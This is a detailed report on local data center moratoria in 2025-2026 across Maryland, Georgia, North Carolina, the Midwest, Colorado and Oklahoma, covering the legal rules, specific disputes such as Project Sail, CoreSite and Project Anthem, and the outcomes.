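On 1 July, within days of the ruling, County Executive Jessica Fitzwater ordered staff to stop accepting or reviewing applications for data centers and the electrical substations that serve them, MeriTalk (2026) reported. This gave opponents who had just lost in court a temporary halt without a vote. The order does not change the overlay or stop work on buildings that already have permits. Fitzwater tied the pause to a state study of data centers due in September.

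In mid-September Fitzwater rejected a proposed deal with a data center developer (Gibson, 2026, *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*). Her pause expires on 31 December 2026 unless she extends it. Once it expires, developers could again apply to build in the overlay under the rules that opponents tried to put to a vote.

### The later pauses and Harford's ban

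Most of Maryland's other pauses came between May and September 2026.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Instrument | Length | Scope or terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore City | 11 May | Council legislation | One year | Centers of 10 MW or more; nine-month study |
| Howard County | After a hearing on 18 May | Council Bill 31-2026 | To 2 November 2027, or until new zoning becomes law | Creates a task force |
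| Harford County | June | Council Bill 26-011 | Permanent | Bans data centers |
| Montgomery County | June | Executive order | Six months | Permits |
| Montgomery County | 28 July | Council legislation | 18 months | Centers of 25 MW or more |
| Washington County | 30 June | Commissioners' vote, 4-1 | 12 months | All applications and plans |
| Caroline County | 21 July | Commissioners' vote | One year | Unincorporated areas |
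| Worcester County | 21 July | Resolution 26-18 | 12 months | Also covers cable landing stations |
| Calvert County | August | Commissioners' vote, unanimous | Six months | New data centers |
| Anne Arundel County | 21 September | Council vote, unanimous | 15 months | Exempts expansions of existing centers |

Baltimore's city council voted on its pause on 11 May, according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2026), though a statement from the civil rights group NAACP (2026) gives the date as 13 May. The NAACP links the pause to a recent surge in bills from BGE, the local utility. Baltimore's threshold of 10 megawatts is much lower than Montgomery County's. Food & Water Watch, the group behind the national campaign, wanted the city to use the year to decide whether to allow such centers at all. By late September, however, council members were weighing regulations for them, according to Opilo's (2026) *What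 we learned this week about Baltimore's plans for data centers*.

Howard County, between Baltimore and Washington, already has several data centers, including one that belongs to the University of Maryland Medical System. They brought the county about $552,000 in the 2025 tax year, The Banner reported. That is less than 3% of the $20 million a year that the industry's study projected for Prince George's County from a single large project, so Howard County had little revenue to lose by waiting. Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026) calls for a task force to consider removing the county's tax credit for data centers, as well as rules on their location, water, energy and noise.

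Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, went further because of Bill Vasilakopoulos's proposal to put a hyperscale campus on his golf course, Mountain Branch. *How 2 political outsiders led the push* (Bansil, 2026) describes how two neighbors with no background in politics, Bryan Cornell and Krissy Flatau, organized the opposition. County Executive Bob Cassilly proposed a permanent ban in May, and the council made it an emergency bill so that it could take effect as soon as he signed it.

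Vasilakopoulos told the council that he was "the target of this legislation" and deserved more than the usual two or three minutes to speak, Baltimore Fishbowl (2026) reported. Others warned that the county would lose jobs or argued that developers could reduce the environmental effects. The council passed the ban unanimously in June. According to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*, it was the first such ban by a Maryland county, and it was still the only one in mid-September.

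Anne Arundel County, south of Baltimore, considered a ban but chose a 15-month pause, according to Gellman (2026) in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*. It exempted expansions of existing facilities, such as the 109,455-square-foot Sandy Farms center near the Baltimore airport. The exemption protects existing businesses, but the county could still gain a good deal of new data center space during the pause.

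Rural counties also adopted pauses. Washington County (2026), in western Maryland, said it needed time to write performance standards and zoning. Hoodline reported that Queen Anne's County, on the Eastern Shore across the Chesapeake Bay, had adopted a pause in June. Two other Eastern Shore counties, Caroline and Worcester, adopted pauses on the same day in July. Worcester County (2026), on the Atlantic coast, announced that its pause also covered the stations where undersea cables come ashore, and that it had suspended zoning appeals about both data centers and those stations.

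In Calvert County, on the western side of the bay, many people at the August hearing thought six months was too short. They asked for a two-year moratorium like those in other Maryland jurisdictions, according to FOX 5 DC's *Calvert County Commissioners unanimously pass 6-month data center moratorium*. Blegay told The BayNet that developers were "shopping jurisdiction to jurisdiction" because neither the state nor the federal government had set rules.

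### The state's impact study

In 2025, state legislators overrode Governor Wes Moore's veto to order a study of data centers. The law assigned the environmental part to the Department of the Environment, the energy part to the Maryland Energy Administration and the economic part to the University of Maryland's business school. Legislative staff had to combine the three parts into one report by 1 September 2026, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025).

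The study could help counties with questions that are hard for them to answer alone, such as how much projects in several counties would together strain the grid. Frederick County's order set its pause to end four months after the study's deadline, which left enough time to use the results if they arrived promptly. It isn't clear whether the agencies met the deadline or what they concluded.

Most counties acted before the state finished its study. *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers* (Azhar, 2026) reports that a bill for a statewide pause stalled in a House committee in February, and that by September environmental groups were pressing the state for a common policy. The pauses in Baltimore, Howard and Anne Arundel counties last until November or December 2027 unless officials end them sooner, so those counties can still use the state's findings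 when they write permanent rules.

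## County and town pauses in Georgia and North Carolina

Georgia's local governments began pausing data centers before Maryland's did. Douglas County, west of Atlanta, adopted a 90-day moratorium in March 2025, and Coweta County, southwest of the city, adopted a 180-day one in May, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025). Four more counties acted in September. North Carolina counties paused cryptocurrency mines as early as 2023, but the state's current run of data center pauses began in December 2025. By early September 2026, GatherGov (2026), a company that tracks public meetings, counted 45 local governments in Georgia and 39 in North Carolina in a formal moratorium process, its two highest state totals.

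### Why Georgia came early

By the fall of 2025, developers in the Atlanta area were planning at least 20 data centers in southern Fulton County and a nine-building, $5 billion campus in Newton County, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Troup County's 90-day pause on data centers*. Georgia exempts data center equipment from sales and use tax until 2032, according to PeachByte's blog post *Data centers Georgia what changed after Jones County*. In December 2025, a month after voters had removed two of the state's five utility commissioners, the commission approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, mostly to supply data centers.

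Georgia left most decisions about location to cities and counties, and few of them had rules for data centers. James Jenkins, a Pike County commissioner, said he had proposed a pause there because "people just don't understand (data centers), yet," according to GPB's *Wave of data center ordinances sweep through GA counties* (2025).

### Which Georgia pauses were in force in early 2026

The inventory *Georgia Moratoria* (2026) lists 24 pauses up to April 2026, eleven of them from the first three months of the year. Covington, Roswell, Griffin, Fayetteville and Thomas County voted in January; Brooks, Bulloch, Newton, Cobb and Hall counties in February; and Polk County in March. Hall County's pause also covered detention centers and high-density housing and followed federal activity on a detention facility, so data centers were only part of the reason for it.

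Several older pauses were also still running. Six counties that had acted in 2025 stood as follows:

| County | Adopted | First term | In force in February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | March 2025 | 90 days | No, expired |
| Coweta | 6 May 2025 | 180 days | No, replaced by an ordinance |
| DeKalb | June 2025 | 100 days | Yes, extended to 23 June |
| Pike | September 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unclear |
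| Troup | 16 September 2025 | 90 days | Probably not |
| Monroe | December 2025 | To 3 March 2026 | Yes |

Troup County, on the Alabama border, adopted its pause after a developer proposed Project West, a $9.7 billion data center that would use nearly 600 megawatts. The county announced a hearing on extending the pause, but the inventory lists it as expired. Monroe County's commissioners approved their resolution 4-1 after a backlash against a large campus near the city of Forsyth. The city has since annexed that site, so the county no longer controls its zoning.

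### Coweta County's pause and Project Sail

Two projects prompted Coweta's pause. In April 2025 commissioners voted 3-2 to rezone land for Project Peach, a $1 billion data center on about 320 acres. Atlas Development, a Georgia company, proposed Project Sail, a $17 billion data center with 13 buildings on about 830 acres near Newnan, the county seat. The industrial real estate company Prologis later joined Project Sail, which would need 900 megawatts, as much as about 720,000 homes use.

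The 6 May pause stopped rezonings and permits for data centers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A new group steps in to develop $17B Project Sail data center* (2025) reported that Project Peach already had its rezoning but Project Sail did not. During an executive session, Commissioner Bill McKenzie said he was "not against data centers, in the least," but wanted them in industrial areas, according to WSB-TV.

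County staff used the pause to draft an ordinance. In August 2025, the environmental news site DeSmog reported in *Data Center Lobbyists Clear the Way for Mega-Projects in Rural Georgia* that public records suggested lobbyists and company representatives had persuaded officials to weaken it. The new draft was less strict on Project Sail than one from July. The county administrator, Michael Fouts, later said that developers may have met staff about their own project but had no chance to "write the ordinance" (DeSmog, *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia*, 2026). Prologis described its involvement as customary and said it had hired no lobbyists in the county. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a company can influence a draft without writing it.

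Coweta County commissioners adopted the ordinance on 16 December 2025. The inventory lists the pause as expiring on 3 November, which would have left a six-week gap before the ordinance was adopted, but Fox 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center* puts its end in December.

On 7 April 2026, Coweta County commissioners voted 3-2 to approve Project Sail under the new ordinance, with 17 conditions. They rezoned the land from rural conservation to industrial, although the county's 2021 comprehensive plan had marked the area for "Rural Places." The debate had taken 15 months (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus*, 2026). The county later paused new proposals again, and a residents' campaign with more than 8,000 members was pursuing legal action over Project Sail (BTW Media, *Coweta County halts new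 data centre proposals*). The first pause delayed the project and let the county impose stricter terms, but the county still approved a data center on rural land.

### DeKalb County's repeated extensions

DeKalb County, on the eastern side of Atlanta, kept extending its pause because commissioners did not adopt rules to replace it. The inventory dates the first 100-day pause to 25 June 2025. A developer had proposed a campus of about a million square feet on 95 acres in Ellenwood, and residents worried about diesel exhaust, water, noise and electric bills. According to Route Fifty's *Data center ‘gold rush’ pits local officials’ hunt for new revenue* (2026), county chief executive Lorraine Cochran-Johnson argued at a town hall that a data center's main benefit might be tax revenue to revitalize a declining community, not its 30 to 70 jobs.

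On 16 December 2025, DeKalb County commissioners extended the pause by six months, with the option of ending it early if they passed new rules in January (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). On 27 January, they unanimously postponed the vote on those rules until 12 May. Commissioner Robert Patrick wanted to wait for the state legislature, according to the local blog PRISM DeKalb (*DeKalb County delays data-center rules vote until May 12*, 2026). *House Bill 1059* (Jackson, Schofield and colleagues, 2026), one of the bills there, proposed a statewide pause.

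The draft rules became stricter. January's version covered office districts as well as industrial ones, according to DeKalb County's *Staff Analysis* (2026). By June the draft confined data centers to industrial areas and required a special permit for most of them. On 9 June the commissioners extended the pause again, through 30 September (WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026)). The vote was 5-2, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Data center moratorium*.

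DeKalb County commissioners rejected the draft two weeks later, according to the county's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*. By then the pause had lasted a year, and the county code still did not define a data center. Officials expected a final vote in September, but it isn't clear how that vote went or whether the pause continued after 30 September.

### Other results in Georgia

On 27 January 2026, city planning officials in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, turned down a data center proposed by Crow Holdings. Two days later the city adopted a 90-day pause, and by 5 March it had prohibited new data centers in every zoning district. Crow Holdings withdrew its appeal on 18 March.

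On 5 May, commissioners in Bulloch County, near Savannah, extended their February pause to the end of the year and voted 5-0 to start work on a ban, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Commissioners extend both moratoriums, step toward outright ban on data centers* (2026).

It is unclear whether a Georgia county can ban data centers completely, but harsh restrictions could discourage most development anyway (McCollum, *Concerned resident speaks at Athens-Clarke County Planning Commission*). Athens-Clarke County ended its pause in April with rules that allow data centers in heavy industrial zones if they use closed-loop cooling. Social Circle, east of Atlanta, now requires a special-use permit even in industrial zones.

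Georgia has no moratorium statute, but zoning changes must still follow a state procedures law. Jones County adopted zoning amendments in September 2025 without giving proper notice, so it had to rescind them. It then used a pause while it restarted the process. The developer of a site of more than 600 acres in the county withdrew after public opposition.

A map by Hunter (2026), published by Georgia Tech, shows that 20 counties and 15 cities in Georgia have added data center rules since 2024, and that 12 more counties are drafting them. Those 32 counties are about a fifth of the state's 159. *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat* (2026), a survey by the law firm Thompson Hine, counted at least 12 pauses still in effect in June, including Monroe County's and one in Clayton County that could last until 31 December.

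### What North Carolina law requires

North Carolina's statute *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets local governments adopt moratoria on development approvals, but not for the purpose of writing new rules for housing. A moratorium can last only as long as the government reasonably needs to fix the problem that led to it.

The board must hold a public hearing first. For a pause of up to 60 days, it must publish notice at least seven days ahead, and a longer pause has to meet the notice and hearing rules for a zoning change. The ordinance must then state:

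- the problem, the alternatives that the board considered, and why they were inadequate
- which approvals the pause covers, and how stopping them will help
- an end date, and why the pause needs to last that long
- what the government will do during the pause, and on what schedule.

Some projects are exempt unless there is an imminent threat to public health or safety. They include those with a valid building permit or a special use permit application that officials have accepted as complete, and those whose developers have spent substantial sums in good-faith reliance on an earlier approval.

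A board can extend a pause only if it has taken all the reasonable steps it promised and new facts justify more time. Anyone harmed by a pause can ask for a fast court hearing, where the local government must prove that it followed the required procedure.

### How Chatham County applied the law

Chatham County, southwest of Durham, adopted a one-year pause on 11 February 2026. The fullest account of the process is the *Complaint* (2026) that the developer Eco TIP West filed against the county. It gives only the developer's side but draws on recordings of the meetings.

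Commissioners added the subject to their agenda on 20 January and called a hearing for the earliest date that met the notice rules and suited them all. The county manager suggested a pause of six to eight months, but the commissioners settled on a year. At the hearing, county planner Hunter Glenn presented the four required statements. The stated problem was mainly that data centers use a lot of water and electricity. The pause would cover all development approvals for data centers, data processing and cryptocurrency mining. Staff would study the effects for four months and then spend six to eight months changing the zoning ordinance, so the work could take the full year.

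Twelve people spoke in favor and four against, and the board voted unanimously. The ordinance was weakest on alternatives, stating only that the county had looked for some and "found none." Eco TIP also argued that the ordinance mistakenly paused "new zoning regulation" instead of development approvals. That argument is less convincing because the phrase appears in a clause that ends the pause when the county approves new regulations.

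The exemption for existing projects led to a lawsuit from Eco TIP, which planned a 750-megawatt data center, including cryptocurrency mining, on land zoned for heavy industry. In October 2025, county planners confirmed in writing that the zoning allowed this use by right because public water and sewer were available. The company said it had spent more than $11 million in reliance on county and state approvals. According to the complaint, when commissioners asked about legal risks in January, the county manager told them there were no active projects that a pause could affect. The planning department refused Eco TIP an exemption in March, and the company sued in April.

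A state judge has since exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The pause still appears to apply to everyone else until February 2027. Most of the permits Eco TIP listed were for demolition, grading, and water and sewer lines, work that could prepare a site for many kinds of industry. If that work is enough for an exemption, owners of other prepared industrial sites could make similar claims.

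Eco TIP based another argument on a state law that bars local governments from "down-zoning" land, which includes reducing its permitted uses, without the owner's written consent. This argument could matter more to other counties. If courts apply the law to data centers, a county could lawfully pause them but be unable to restrict them afterward on land where its zoning already allows them.

Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, adopted a one-year pause in April, and its hearing notice listed seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte LLC as exempt, according to *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026). The exemption gave the company little reason to sue.

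### From Gates County to Charlotte

Gates County, in rural northeastern North Carolina, adopted a one-year pause in December 2025 after staff heard that developers were looking at the region. Canton, a mountain town, voted on the same day as Chatham, after inquiries about turning a former paper mill into a data center or cryptocurrency mine. Kings Mountain, west of Charlotte, voted 5-2 on 24 February for a 182-day pause. Apex, a Raleigh suburb, did not vote until 14 April, after public opposition had led a developer to withdraw. At least five other towns and counties adopted pauses that month.

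By June, dozens of local governments in North Carolina had adopted data center moratoria, from Charlotte, the state's largest city, to Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city near the coast (Thomae, 2026, *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*). Charlotte's council voted unanimously on 8 June for a 150-day pause, due to end in early November. Activists from the Party for Socialism and Liberation had knocked on doors near a data center that American Tower was building and found that many residents had not heard of it. The pause probably came too late to stop that project, since state law exempts any project with a valid building permit.

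Durham County's pause, adopted in August, exempts projects smaller than 100,000 square feet, despite public opposition to the exemption (Platt, 2026, *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers*). Cary, near Raleigh, chose an 18-month pause, which may be hard to defend. A lawyer who spoke at a hearing in the town of Clyde put the practical limit at about one year.

These end dates come mainly from a list by WFAE (2026), a Charlotte public radio station:

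| Place | Length | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| Gates County | One year | About 16 December 2026 |
| Wendell | About eight months | 31 December 2026 |
| Chatham County | One year | February 2027 |
| Raleigh | Six months | 6 April 2027 |
| Apex | One year | April 2027 |
| Orange County | One year | April 2027 |
| Durham County | Nine months | May 2027 |
| Cary | 18 months | February 2028 |

### How the two states differed

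Georgia's pauses were initially shorter than North Carolina's. Of the 11 Georgia pauses adopted from January to March 2026, only Thomas County's was originally set to last more than about six months. In North Carolina, nine of the 12 data center pauses that the inventory lists as adopted between December and April were for a year. North Carolina's statute probably explains much of the difference, because it requires boards to justify any extension with new facts. That gives them good reason to set a long enough pause at the start, while Georgia boards could begin with 90 days and add more. Newton County's pause, for example, began as an emergency measure of about a month and was extended to almost eight months.

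Specific projects prompted many of Georgia's 2025 pauses, but by early 2026 boards in both states were often adopting pauses before anyone had applied. Because Georgia started earlier, more of its pauses have already led to permanent rules, while most of North Carolina's longer pauses are still running.

### The case against a pause

Most of these votes were unanimous, but some boards rejected a moratorium. A proposal in Forsyth County, North Carolina, failed around the end of September after the county attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*). Chatham's experience supports that concern, though a board can reduce the risk by identifying exempt projects in advance, as Rowan did. A month after the Forsyth proposal failed, organizers of a press conference in Chatham named Forsyth among six counties calling for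 a statewide pause, which would spare counties from defending their own (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

In July, commissioners in Stokes County, north of Winston-Salem, rejected a six-month pause that their planning board had recommended (Diaz, *Stokes commission rejects six-month data center moratorium*, 2026). They had earlier rezoned land for a data center, and residents had sued to overturn that decision, according to Inside Climate News' *In N.C., Stokes County Approves a Data Center Rezoning*. Officials in Lee County, south of Chatham, said that a moratorium could not stop a project already under way (Sandhills News, *Lee County says moratorium can't stop data center*, 2026). They may well be right under the state's exemptions, but a pause could still cover later proposals.

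Michael Smith, who leads Chatham's economic development corporation, opposed the pause because homes made up 90 percent of the county's tax base. He estimated that a $2 billion data center would add $12 million in tax revenue. He also said the county already confined data centers to heavy industrial districts, away from subdivisions.

In Bryan County, Georgia, Commission Chairman Carter Infinger considered a pause unnecessary because the county's ordinances did not permit data centers. "There's nothing to put a moratorium on," he said, according to the Statesboro Herald's *SE Georgia leaders discuss data centers as community concerns rise*. Neighboring Bulloch County did not list data centers as a permitted use either, but its commissioners adopted a pause while they decided whether to regulate or prohibit them.

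## Pauses in the rest of the Midwest, Colorado and Oklahoma

Like Bulloch County, Georgia, Madison, Wisconsin, had no definition of a data center in its zoning code and no rules for one. On 13 January 2026 its Common Council voted unanimously to stop approving new data centers larger than 10,000 square feet for a year, although nobody had applied to build one. Cities in Minnesota, Ohio, Colorado and Oklahoma adopted pauses over the following months. Denver and Tulsa let construction continue on disputed projects that were already being built when they voted.

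### Madison's pause without a project

Madison's city staff had treated data centers as "telecommunications centers," an outdated category with few controls. Without new rules, almost any type of data center could open in the city's business areas, according to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions*. Construction Owners, a trade news site, reported that local activist groups had rallied for a statewide pause just before the proposed moratorium reached the council. Alder (council member) Sabrina Madison listed the mayor and twelve alders as sponsors in *Note on video explainer + Meeting and Event Highlights* (2026).

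The pause applies only to data centers that are the main use of a property, so a research lab or office building can still add a server room. City staff found three stand-alone data centers in Madison, all smaller than 10,000 square feet, and the city has received no complaints about them. The size threshold still allows more centers like these. The planning director told the council that staff needed 12 months to develop and adopt permanent rules, according to Government Technology.

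Wisconsin law limited what those rules could contain. A city there can regulate land uses, the size of buildings and lots, and distances from neighboring property. It can't regulate a data center's water use, energy use, energy sources or effect on electric rates, and its zoning can't treat AI data centers differently from other data centers. In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison* reported that city planners also said any community benefit agreements with operators would have to be made outside land-use planning. The council therefore couldn't address most of the complaints that had driven pauses elsewhere.

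The proposed ordinance sorts data centers by floor area:

| Floor area | Where Madison would allow it |
|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 sq ft | Business and commercial districts |
| 10,000 to 50,000 sq ft | Most employment districts and campus institutional districts |
| 50,000 to 75,000 sq ft | Industrial districts, at least 500 feet from residential areas and 300 feet from other non-industrial areas |
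| Above 75,000 sq ft | Nowhere |

Data centers larger than 10,000 square feet would have to be at least 1,000 feet apart, which would prevent a developer from assembling a campus out of smaller buildings. Their developers would also have to show before construction that they could meet the city's noise limits. Staff first suggested a cap of 100,000 square feet and a 300-foot buffer from homes, then tightened both after public comments in the fall.

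City staff expect the limits to keep cooling equipment no louder than that of similar-sized buildings already in Madison. The limits would do less to reduce electricity use. A 75,000-square-foot center with hyperscale power density would draw 15 to 30 megawatts, and the city has no authority to require it to use less.

The council received the ordinance on 24 November, and the Plan Commission is due to vote on a recommendation on 11 January 2027. The pause expires on 24 January, but the council could approve a short extension to finish specific work. The city says it can't use the pause to block development indefinitely or to wait for the state to write rules.

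Other Wisconsin governments chose longer pauses. Dane County, which includes Madison, paused hyperscale centers for 18 months, and Manitowoc County adopted an 18-month pause on 28 April, according to *Wisconsin Moratoria* (2026). Sheboygan's council voted unanimously in July for a 12-month pause, with a possible six-month extension. The official who proposed it told The Business News that Dane County's effort had inspired her. Her statement is more direct evidence of imitation than the matching dates in Bommarito's inventory. In Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, a data center dispute led to a referendum.

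### Minnesota's city pauses

Eagan, a suburb south of St. Paul, adopted a one-year pause on new data centers in February 2026 and may have been the first Minnesota city to do so, according to MPR News' *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments* (2026). One speaker told the council that data centers had come to Minnesota for its water, which was abundant but not infinite. The city planned to study data centers and cryptocurrency operations. The mayor wanted to know how the effects of a large data center in Minnesota would differ from those in Virginia or Georgia.

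In neighboring Inver Grove Heights, the developer QLevr proposed a 54,000-square-foot data center, smaller than most hyperscale centers in the state. Residents filled the council chamber to oppose data centers. MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the council postponed its decision once, then voted 3-2 on 26 June for a one-year pause. Both suburbs took the full year that Minnesota's moratorium statute allows.

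Minneapolis adopted a shorter pause, through 21 November 2026, and exempted downtown data centers smaller than 350,000 square feet, according to Daily Planet DC (2026). That is 35 times Madison's threshold. A building just under the limit could draw up to 140 megawatts, about as much as 112,000 homes. The exemption may suit a downtown where data centers occupy parts of existing buildings, but it allows projects far larger than the one that caused alarm in Inver Grove Heights. Outside downtown, the pause covered expansions as well as new centers. Council members were to use the time to update zoning and publish a report on environmental effects, permitting and utilities. It isn't clear whether they extended the pause in November.

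### Ohio, Illinois and Missouri

Ohio had more February entries in Bommarito's inventory than any other state, but its local governments did not all agree to pause. Early in 2026, the council in Urbana, a small city west of Columbus, reversed its position and paused data centers larger than 10,000 square feet for a year. The vote delayed a project that people had argued about for months. Mayor Bill Bean called it a good "learning experience" for everyone involved, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council approves moratorium to suspend progress on data center project*. Urbana acted by resolution instead of ordinance, which could weaken its position if the developer sued.

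Columbus, the state capital, refused to pause. In July its council proposed regulations instead, and more than a dozen people objected at a public hearing, many calling for a moratorium. Councilmember Christopher Wyche had already told reporters the city was not proposing one, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026). No data center company or industry expert spoke at the hearing. Developers could still apply before the new rules passed, as in St. Charles Parish, Louisiana.

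Cleveland's council approved a three-month pause on stand-alone data centers, through 16 October 2026. The City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) says that the council could add up to three months, which would extend the pause to mid-January 2027 at the latest. By comparison, Madison's staff needed more than ten months just to bring an ordinance to their council.

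In Illinois, Mattoon's council voted on 1 September to pause data centers larger than 21,780 square feet, or half an acre. The pause also covers land up to 1.5 miles outside the city, where Mattoon has zoning authority, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). So a developer can't avoid it by buying a farm just beyond the city limits, as developers have in Texas.

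The board of aldermen in Ava, a small city in southern Missouri, considered a one-year pause on 9 June but delayed the final vote by two weeks so that residents could comment again, according to the Douglas County Herald's *Public input sought on data center moratorium*. It isn't clear how that vote went. In Indiana, Marshall County's two-year pause began in February 2025 and runs until early 2027.

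### Denver's pause and the CoreSite campus

On 23 February 2026, Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, and members of the city council announced that they would seek a moratorium. The Denver Gazette (2026) reported that they initially expected it to last several months. Johnston said that data centers strengthened the economy but that the city's policies had to change along with the industry. Councilman Darrell Watson emphasized energy and water.

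Residents of Globeville and Elyria-Swansea, in north Denver, had spent about a year opposing a three-building data center campus by CoreSite, a Denver company. Their neighborhoods already had three interstate highways, an oil refinery, a gas power station and a 4.5-square-mile area contaminated by old smelters, according to The Colorado Sun. The GES Coalition, a local nonprofit, attributed this "cumulative burden" to decades of zoning, redlining and highway construction in a petition. It wanted a binding agreement with CoreSite instead of voluntary promises. Some neighbors also objected that data centers support surveillance of immigrants, a concern that zoning can't address.

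CoreSite's campus is small compared with Comanche Circle in Texas. It would draw about 18 megawatts in its first phase and 65 to 75 when complete, according to *What’s the status of massive data centers in Colorado?* (Booth, 2026). The neighbors objected less to its size than to its location, very close to homes in an already polluted area.

The city council held its hearing on 18 May, and nearly 60 people signed up to speak. Jesus Loaiza wanted a ban instead of a pause. Julian Aguilar of the electrical workers' union, IBEW Local 68, said CoreSite's project could provide ten years of wages and benefits for members. The Downtown Denver Partnership, a business group, took no side on the bill but said it was reasonable to pause before writing regulations. After more than two hours of testimony, Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to the neighbors for letting the project go ahead, which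 she called "a misstep," according to Denver7.

The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months* (2026) reported that the council then voted unanimously for a one-year pause on permits and site plans for projects whose primary use is a data center. The pause took effect on 21 May, almost three months after the announcement, which left developers time to file applications first. New Orleans avoided that risk by starting its pause on the day of the motion.

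*Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that CoreSite could finish its first building, which already had its approvals, but that the pause blocked the other two. By Booth's figures, those two buildings account for roughly 50 of the campus's planned megawatts, or about three-quarters. A CoreSite spokesperson said the moratorium was "not about CoreSite," but the company had the most at stake in the rules that would follow. The ordinance created a working group to study noise, air pollution, energy and zoning, and the pause is due to run until May 2027.

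### Lochbuie's five-year moratorium

According to *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development* (Wilson, 2026), Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, adopted a five-year moratorium in the summer of 2026, the longest in Colorado. Its mayor wrote the proposal after hearing complaints about water, noise and pollution at town meetings. The meeting on the proposal drew the largest crowd the mayor had ever seen there.

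In *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too*, the mayor, Jeffrey (2026), defended the moratorium mainly as a way to protect the town's water supply. Colorado depends heavily on mountain snowpack, the Colorado River system has been under strain for years, and reservoirs have fallen while the population has grown. Heat and drought have made the shortage worse. Jeffrey argued that under these conditions the town can't risk a large data center that might use as much water as all of Lochbuie.

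The comparison is plausible for a center with evaporative cooling, since the highest users need as much water as nearly 17,000 homes, based on the rate of use in the Hood County estimates. But the town could address the danger by limiting water use, which would still allow data centers with closed-loop cooling. Jeffrey also argued that data centers create few permanent jobs, which gives the town less reason to accept any risk to its water supply.

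The five-year moratorium is temporary, but its length is hard to defend as time to write rules, the usual legal basis for a pause. Most local governments have taken a year or less, and even Harvey County, Kansas, took only about three years. Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, adopted a 180-day pause in October 2025 and replaced it with regulations the following February, according to *Colorado Moratoria* (2026). *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*, in the Pagosa Daily Post, reported that county officials then expected a proposal for a $15 billion data center on land used mainly for winter wheat.

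Jeffrey's water argument also doesn't depend on a study, and it supports a permanent ban or strict water standards rather than a five-year pause. Colorado will still rely on snowpack in 2031, so if scarce water justifies keeping data centers out now, it will probably justify it then. At a meeting on 21 July the mayor also said residents needed time "to let their voices be heard," but a town can hold hearings within months. For a developer choosing a site this year, a five-year pause would be little different from a ban. No developer appears to have sought a site in Lochbuie, so a court may never have to decide whether five years is reasonable.

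Larimer County, in northern Colorado, has extended a 30-day pause to 13 months. The county had no data center applications when it adopted the pause in January 2026. Commissioners extended it in February and again in July, and it now runs to 25 February 2027. Each extension required another vote, whereas Lochbuie's board need not reconsider until 2031. Broomfield, a city north of Denver, voted unanimously on 7 July for an 18-month pause on centers that need at least 10 megawatts, a length chosen partly to allow for possible delays, according to Denver7's *Broomfield approves 18-month pause on data center development* (2026).

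Lochbuie's moratorium applies only within the town. After the vote, a developer proposed a data center in neighboring Brighton, and Lochbuie residents feared that they would get its noise, lights and traffic with no say over it. The developer withdrew after Brighton residents opposed the project, and Brighton's council advanced a one-year pause that was still awaiting final approval on 21 October. Weld County, which includes part of Lochbuie, had no definition of data centers in its code (Weld County, 2026), but it worked on zoning rules without imposing a moratorium. In April, it allowed centers that draw less than 50 megawatts in industrial areas outside cities and towns, Wilson reported.

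### Tulsa's pause and Project Anthem

Tulsa, Oklahoma, classified data centers as low-impact industry in 2024, according to *Oklahoma Moratoria*. This allowed them in light-industrial zones, which are meant for businesses with few or no harmful effects on their surroundings. A developer then proposed Project Anthem, a $1 billion data center on 340 acres in east Tulsa, and residents objected to its likely use of water and power.

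Tulsa councilor Laura Bellis proposed a 365-day pause on accepting applications and issuing building permits for data centers, with an exception and an appeal process, according to the council's agenda (City of Tulsa, 2026). On 25 March, the day of the vote, her colleague Phil Lakin asked for 90 days instead, with an extension if the planners needed it. He feared a year would discourage businesses that benefit from hyperscale centers. Bellis wanted to give the planning office enough time to write recommendations and take them through public review, and called nine months "a reasonable compromise," according to the local news site Tulsa Flyer (2026).

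All 19 speakers supported a pause. Councilor Jackie Dutton said she would support an indefinite one because developers were putting data centers in Tulsa's underserved communities, including her district. The council voted unanimously for a pause through 31 December.

2 News Oklahoma reported that councilors also exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem. The pause did not affect Project Clydesdale, another large data center already under construction in north Tulsa. Morgan, in *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*, called Project Anthem the only major data center project still in the pipeline in Tulsa County. The pause therefore spared the project that had caused the dispute, stopped no other major project then publicly known in the city, and could only keep out later ones.

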